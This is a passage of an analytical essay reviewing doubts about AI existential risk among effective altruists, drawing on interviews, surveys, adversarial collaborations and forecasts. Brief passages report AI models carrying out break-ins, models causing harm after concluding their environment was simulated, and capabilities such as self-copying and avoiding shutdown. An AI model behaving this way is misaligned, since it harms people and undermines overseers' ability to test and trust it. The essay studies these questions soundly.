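Four days after Trötzmüller's post, Lifland published *Reasons I’ve been hesitant about high levels of near-ish AI risk*, in which he examined his own doubts. He knew the arguments well, but he noticed that he had a reason to dismiss both experts and non-experts who worried about AI. He thought the AI experts' conclusion was too convenient and that the non-experts didn't know enough. He also described a motive for doubt, which was that someone who predicts doom can be embarrassed but can never enjoy being right, because everyone will be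 dead. He classed these hesitations, along with his dislike of Yudkowsky's style, as probably unjustified.

Lifland took other doubts more seriously: many smart people disagreed, predictions about technology are often wrong, and the story of a coming utopia or apocalypse resembles a religious one. He still concluded that AI was the biggest known existential risk by a substantial margin. He is only one person, and he already leaned that way, but his example shows that someone can share most of the interviewees' suspicions about the community while accepting its conclusion.

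Shared sources matter more than motives when people count opinions. If a hundred people believe something because they read the same book, their agreement shows mainly that the book persuades people like them. In statistics, if *n* people make errors of about the same size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, their average is as reliable as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. For 59 people, that is about two independent people if the correlation is 0.5, and only about nine if it is 0.1.

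The same issue came up in 2026, when the organizers of the February summit published their survey of AI safety leaders. One critic complained that they had invited people partly for agreeing with a cluster of ideas, given them memos by central members of that cluster, polled them, and reported that leaders agreed. An organizer accepted that an event about existential risk selects for people who worry about it, but doubted that the memos had much effect, because many attendees probably answered before reading them. Another critic asked whether the organizers had invited the sharpest opponents of the consensus, including campaigners for a pause and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee thought that about half of the five groups this critic listed were decently represented.

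The critics are right that the median of 25% can't be taken as expert opinion in general. But the individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%, so these people didn't agree, whatever reading they had in common. The interviewee who suspected an echo chamber had a good reason not to be impressed by the number of worried EAs, though not a reason to think the worry mistaken.

### Where the work has an effect

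One interviewee thought EA money was going to the wrong places. In this person's view, small groups at well-funded companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind had driven progress in both AI capabilities and alignment. Theoretical work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, and at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute had added little beyond making the topic respectable. The interviewee argued that outsiders couldn't examine the leading models, so donors should try to influence the companies, the people who join them, or the regulators.

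Much of this looks right. Both institutes stopped doing technical research in 2024, when Bostrom's closed and MIRI turned to advocacy. MATS Research reports that building safety measures into commercial models "cannot be studied outside frontier labs". But small organizations have found a role as inspectors. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and all four companies took part. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR investigate the four break-ins, with access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides consent. METR has the access that the interviewee thought outsiders lacked, but only for as long as the companies allow it.

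Another interviewee, who had worked in development, had seen no clear explanation of how the work would lower the risk (a "theory of change"). In their experience, nice-sounding ideas without evidence tend to fail and often make things worse. A related complaint was about prizes worth thousands of dollars for imagining future worlds with AI, when the same money could save children's lives.

Parts of such an account now exist. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a test the model hadn't trained on, which may partly explain why its newer models behave better. This connects research to behavior, but the account still doesn't connect better behavior in tests to a lower risk of extinction. Anthropic is cautious too, because the newer models did harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. The leaders at the summit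 also disagreed about having AI do the alignment research, a central part of the plan. Some thought it was workable, while others asked how it differed from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best. Someone used to judging health programs by controlled trials would still find this weak evidence.

One blunt question in Part 2 was why nobody was talking about a total ban on AI development if the danger is so great. This is a fair test of whether people believe what they say about the danger, though someone who does might still keep quiet about a ban that seems hopeless. By 2026 people were talking about a ban. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported on September 23 that Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until a new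 federal department had written safety rules. Employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind.

Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That is close to the usual meaning of AGI, so the ban would cover more than its name suggests. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress and has not become law. According to Reason, Casar in November called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

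A ban would still face one interviewee's objection that rogue researchers make the risk impossible to reduce. This person asked how anyone could know that no human has been cloned. Training a leading model is harder to hide than cloning because it takes far more equipment, and Sanders and Casar also propose export controls and international agreements. The objection gets stronger if training becomes much cheaper.

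### Long timelines and less spending

Some interviewees wanted to spend less on AI safety because they thought AGI was a long way off. One said investing in it would make a lot of sense if AGI were coming in 50 to 60 years, but expected AGI later than that and would put nuclear weapons and bioweapons first. When Trötzmüller asked what would follow if AGI came in 20 years, the interviewee said, "let's invest a lot of effort, even if it's not likely to succeed".

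This interviewee's view therefore depends on timelines, and by 2026 their argument for low spending probably no longer held. Even in their cautious forecast, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts consider AGI more likely than not within 50 to 60 years. The summit attendees' median forecast of 2033 is well within the 20-year limit.

A median forecast also leaves a chance that AI arrives much sooner. In a comment on Levin's post, Todd suggested treating its arrival as equally likely each year, and estimated that even odds within 20 years correspond to a chance of about 3.5% a year. At that rate, there is a 16% chance that it arrives within five years. Someone who plans as though they had the full 20 years will be too late in some of the cases that matter most.

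But shorter timelines don't favor every kind of spending. If AGI is two years away, paying for a student's doctorate in alignment will do little good. The interviewee's rule would therefore need a lower limit as well as an upper one.

Timelines also divided the summit attendees, although nearly all of them took the danger seriously. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward giving more resources to preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned toward giving less, and on average the whole group slightly favored giving less. Since 43 of the 59 wanted more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power, many of those who expected AGI later probably wanted to shift resources within AI safety rather than shrink the field.

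## Whether answering the doubts changed minds

Trötzmüller concluded from the interviews that skeptics needed better explanations, and at least one interviewee agreed. This person could read GiveWell's charity evaluations when donating through it, and wanted AI safety researchers to make an equally public case that their projects worked. "I don't want to read short stories by Eliezer Yudkowsky any more," they said. Another remark under the same heading was that everything about AI safety seemed to be explained by analogy, and that researchers should say so openly if they didn't yet have equations or well-defined problems.

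Better writing can meet only part of this request, because writers can't replace a story with a technical account unless researchers have one.

### Three proposals

Trötzmüller suggested three projects. The first was a library of answers modelled on Skeptical Science, a website that responds to arguments against climate science at several levels of difficulty. The second was a "support hotline" where curious EAs outside the field could ask questions and get reading suggestions. The third was another round of interviews, this time with lots of counterarguments from him, using double crux, a method in which two people who disagree look for a point on which both their views depend.

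A commenter called Marshall doubted that Skeptical Science was a good model. That site mostly rebuts misinformation, which it can do because climate scientists largely agree. Marshall asked whether experts agreed as much about AI, and whether anyone had thoroughly refuted the skeptics' strongest arguments. If not, Marshall thought, more groundwork should come first. Eli Rose replied that there was no such consensus and that it was unclear who the experts would be. Rose suggested that technical AI researchers were perhaps the best candidates, but that working on particular problems doesn't make them good at forecasting where the field is going or what it will do to the world. Marshall then argued that a young field gains more from debating skeptics than from a campaign to educate them, which suits a mature field.

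Marshall seems right. Some objections in the catalogue rest on mistakes that a library of rebuttals could correct. Others, such as the doubt that spending on AI safety makes AI much safer, still have no good answer, and the editors of a site built for rebuttals would be tempted to publish weak answers to them.

Another commenter, niplav, thought rigorous texts already existed but people didn't recommend them enough. niplav named Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines, Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and, to a lesser extent, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*. niplav was disappointed to keep meeting curious EAs who had read only two of the bleakest posts about AI, but admitted that a skeptic might not bother with a report of over 100 pages. A former skeptic in the same thread said that a shorter essay by Cotra, *Why AI alignment could be hard with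 modern deep learning*, would probably have persuaded them. Yudkowsky's stories hadn't persuaded them, because the stories didn't use machine learning concepts and the people they knew who understood machine learning weren't worried.

### A guide with a branch for each objection

Trötzmüller later built something close to his first proposal. In February 2023, he and Vael Gates, who had been interviewing AI researchers about the same arguments, released an interactive guide as part of the "AI Risk Discussions" website. The guide's five chapters cover when generally capable AI will arrive, the alignment problem, instrumental incentives, the ways AI might be dangerous, and working on safety.

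Each chapter opens with an argument, and readers say whether they agree. Those who disagree can choose from several objections, each leading to a short article with possible counterarguments. They then mark whether they find the counterarguments plausible and return to the chapter. The chapter on dangers is brief and has no counterarguments. This format spares readers the replies to objections they don't hold, which a long article can't do. On the last page, readers could compare their answers with the average visitor's.

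Trötzmüller and Gates said that they weren't necessarily trying to convince anyone, and they had doubts about their format, in which readers get a limited choice of objections "and then they get lots of text trying to counter their arguments". They wondered whether this might create resistance in some people, and whether the harm might outweigh the good. Trötzmüller also thought some of the arguments could be more solid.

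The poll could have shown which replies readers found plausible. An archived copy of the site's *Interviews* page still lists the guide and the researchers' transcripts, but it has no poll results. Even full results would be weak evidence on the worry over resistance, since irritated readers are likely to leave before the last page. One commenter had the better idea of having the same 100 or so safety researchers go through the guide every year and report how their answers changed. Doing this with skeptics would have been a fair test of the guide, but there is no sign that anyone did.

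### Ninety-seven conversations

Most of the guide's objections came from Gates's interviews with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the other five through recommendations. The invitation emails offered payment and didn't mention AI safety, so they didn't favor skeptics as Trötzmüller's invitation did by asking for people who thought the concerns overblown. But Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% replied, and thought this favored sociable people who had time or wanted the money.

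The researchers Gates interviewed raised many of the same objections as Trötzmüller's EAs. Those who thought AGI would never come mostly said they couldn't see it emerging from current progress. Those who rejected the argument about instrumental incentives usually said designers wouldn't give a system an objective that caused the problem, or that people would supervise it. Some wanted examples of the danger in existing systems before they would consider working on it. The two groups came from different places, so these objections are evidently not peculiar to EA. Seventeen researchers worried more about people misusing AI. This common theme in Gates's interviews is nearly absent from Trötzmüller's, though he had excluded deliberate misuse from his first question.

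Gates presented the main arguments for concern in conversations lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 answered. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it led them to take new action at work.

Among people who had at some point called the alignment argument valid, 45% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, compared with about 60% of those who never had. These are high figures for a single conversation with a stranger, but people weren't asked which way their beliefs had moved. Some of the doubters may have become more worried, while others may have come away with a clearer idea of why they weren't.

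A similar problem affects the finding that 24 of 58 researchers (41%) said they had changed their minds during the interview. They could have changed their minds about anything. Gates also tended not to ask people who seemed very unlikely to have changed their minds, especially if they were frustrated. If none of the 39 without an answer had changed their minds, the share would be 25%. The answers do seem informative, because people who said yes were more likely to report a lasting effect months later. But the researchers reported both to Gates, who had interviewed them, and there was no comparison group. OpenAI also released DALL-E 2 in those months, so a researcher's views could have shifted without any interview.

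Thirteen researchers had said they might be interested in working on alignment, but none of the 11 who answered the later question reported doing anything new. With so few people, this could be luck. If each had a 15% chance of acting, none of the 11 would act about one time in six.

The closest later equivalent of the hotline was probably Arkose, a nonprofit that held one-on-one calls with 311 machine learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. The calls averaged 37 minutes, and only 4% of people had more than one. Just over half gave feedback straight afterwards, and 78% of those said the call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. Assuming the people who gave no feedback got nothing from their calls, that is about 41% of everyone who had one. Most of these people were probably not skeptics, since someone who thinks the subject is overblown has little reason to book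 a call about it. Arkose closed because it couldn't find funding.

### What researchers like to read

Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, tested recommendations like niplav's on machine learning researchers. About 28 researchers who had published conference papers went through eight texts and talks in a fixed order. They rated how much they liked and agreed with each one, and how informative it was. They preferred technical material by people in their own field, and their favorite was a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt. The two least popular items were a talk by Carlsmith on the subject of his report and the Cotra essay that the former skeptic had praised. In their comments, researchers complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

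The sample was small. Everyone also went through the items in the same order, so Carlsmith's talk, which came fourth, may have affected the ratings of later items, including Cotra's essay. Still, the result is a useful warning for anyone choosing an introduction, because Gates and Burns thought both unpopular pieces were great.

The study measured approval of the texts, not whether they changed minds. One reader pointed out that some of the better-liked texts say less about existential risk, and that the two least popular are perhaps the most direct about it. A text may be popular because it gives readers less to accept. This reader suggested asking people how much each text had changed their views on the risk. Another saw a "risky presupposition" that the arguments were correct and only the framing needed work. Trötzmüller's advice to his readers depends on the same assumption.

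### Eight weeks of looking for a crux

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a study much closer to the double crux interviews. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people skeptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about it. Over eight weeks, they read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

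The median skeptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but the skeptics weren't responsible for all of that drop. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

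Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Many of Trötzmüller's interviewees had doubted predictions about when powerful AI would arrive, but timing doesn't explain the result either. Skeptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the concerned group gave 88%. The groups differed on what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others.

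Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a good question of this kind with a skeptic who puts the risk at 1%. There is a 20% chance of an alarming answer, which would raise the skeptic's estimate to about 3.4%, still far below the concerned group's. Otherwise, the estimate would fall to 0.4%.

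The interviews are the strongest evidence against expecting explanation to settle the matter, though they cover only 22 unusual people, chosen because they disagreed strongly. People also fail to converge on subjects other than AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. The skeptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their minds. If they meant it, the break-ins by AI models in 2026 should have affected them more than a better guide would.

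### Newcomers and people who know the arguments

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives the best case for Trötzmüller's view. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those invited, using statements drawn from 42 of Gates's interviews. Of them, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence (the argument about instrumental incentives) or had only heard the name. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field concludes that communication should begin by explaining them.

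Concern may lead to familiarity as well as the reverse, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The sample also included about ten safety researchers, who are mostly worried and would certainly know the terms. The most concerned experts knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so inferring cause from correlation would equally suggest that studying it reduces concern.

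*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) tested this more directly at a Harvard talk in March 2026 by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. It compared answers from 89 people before and after about an hour of talk, moderated conversation and audience questions. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

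| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who already knew the arguments changed their views little, which is consistent with the Forecasting Research Institute's result. The fall among experts is based on only two people. Familiarity also didn't predict how worried people were beforehand, which is evidence against the idea that doubters just haven't read enough.

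The event shows less about skeptics, because this audience had chosen to hear a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and half of them already put the risk at roughly even odds or higher. There was no control group, and the speaker co-wrote the study. People answered the second survey right after hearing him, and Kestin and Soares concede that respondents may have felt some pressure to agree. Unlike Gates, they did not survey people again months later.

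Most of Trötzmüller's interviewees had spent at most 50 hours on the subject, so they were neither newcomers nor experts. Judging by the Harvard figures, a good explanation might have moved some of them a little. In November 2023 Kabir Kumar commented under the post that he'd be interested to see how many of the 22 had changed their minds by then. Nobody answered, and Trötzmüller doesn't seem to have published a follow-up. One would be easy to run, because some interviewees had said in advance what would change their minds, such as AGI being only 20 years away.
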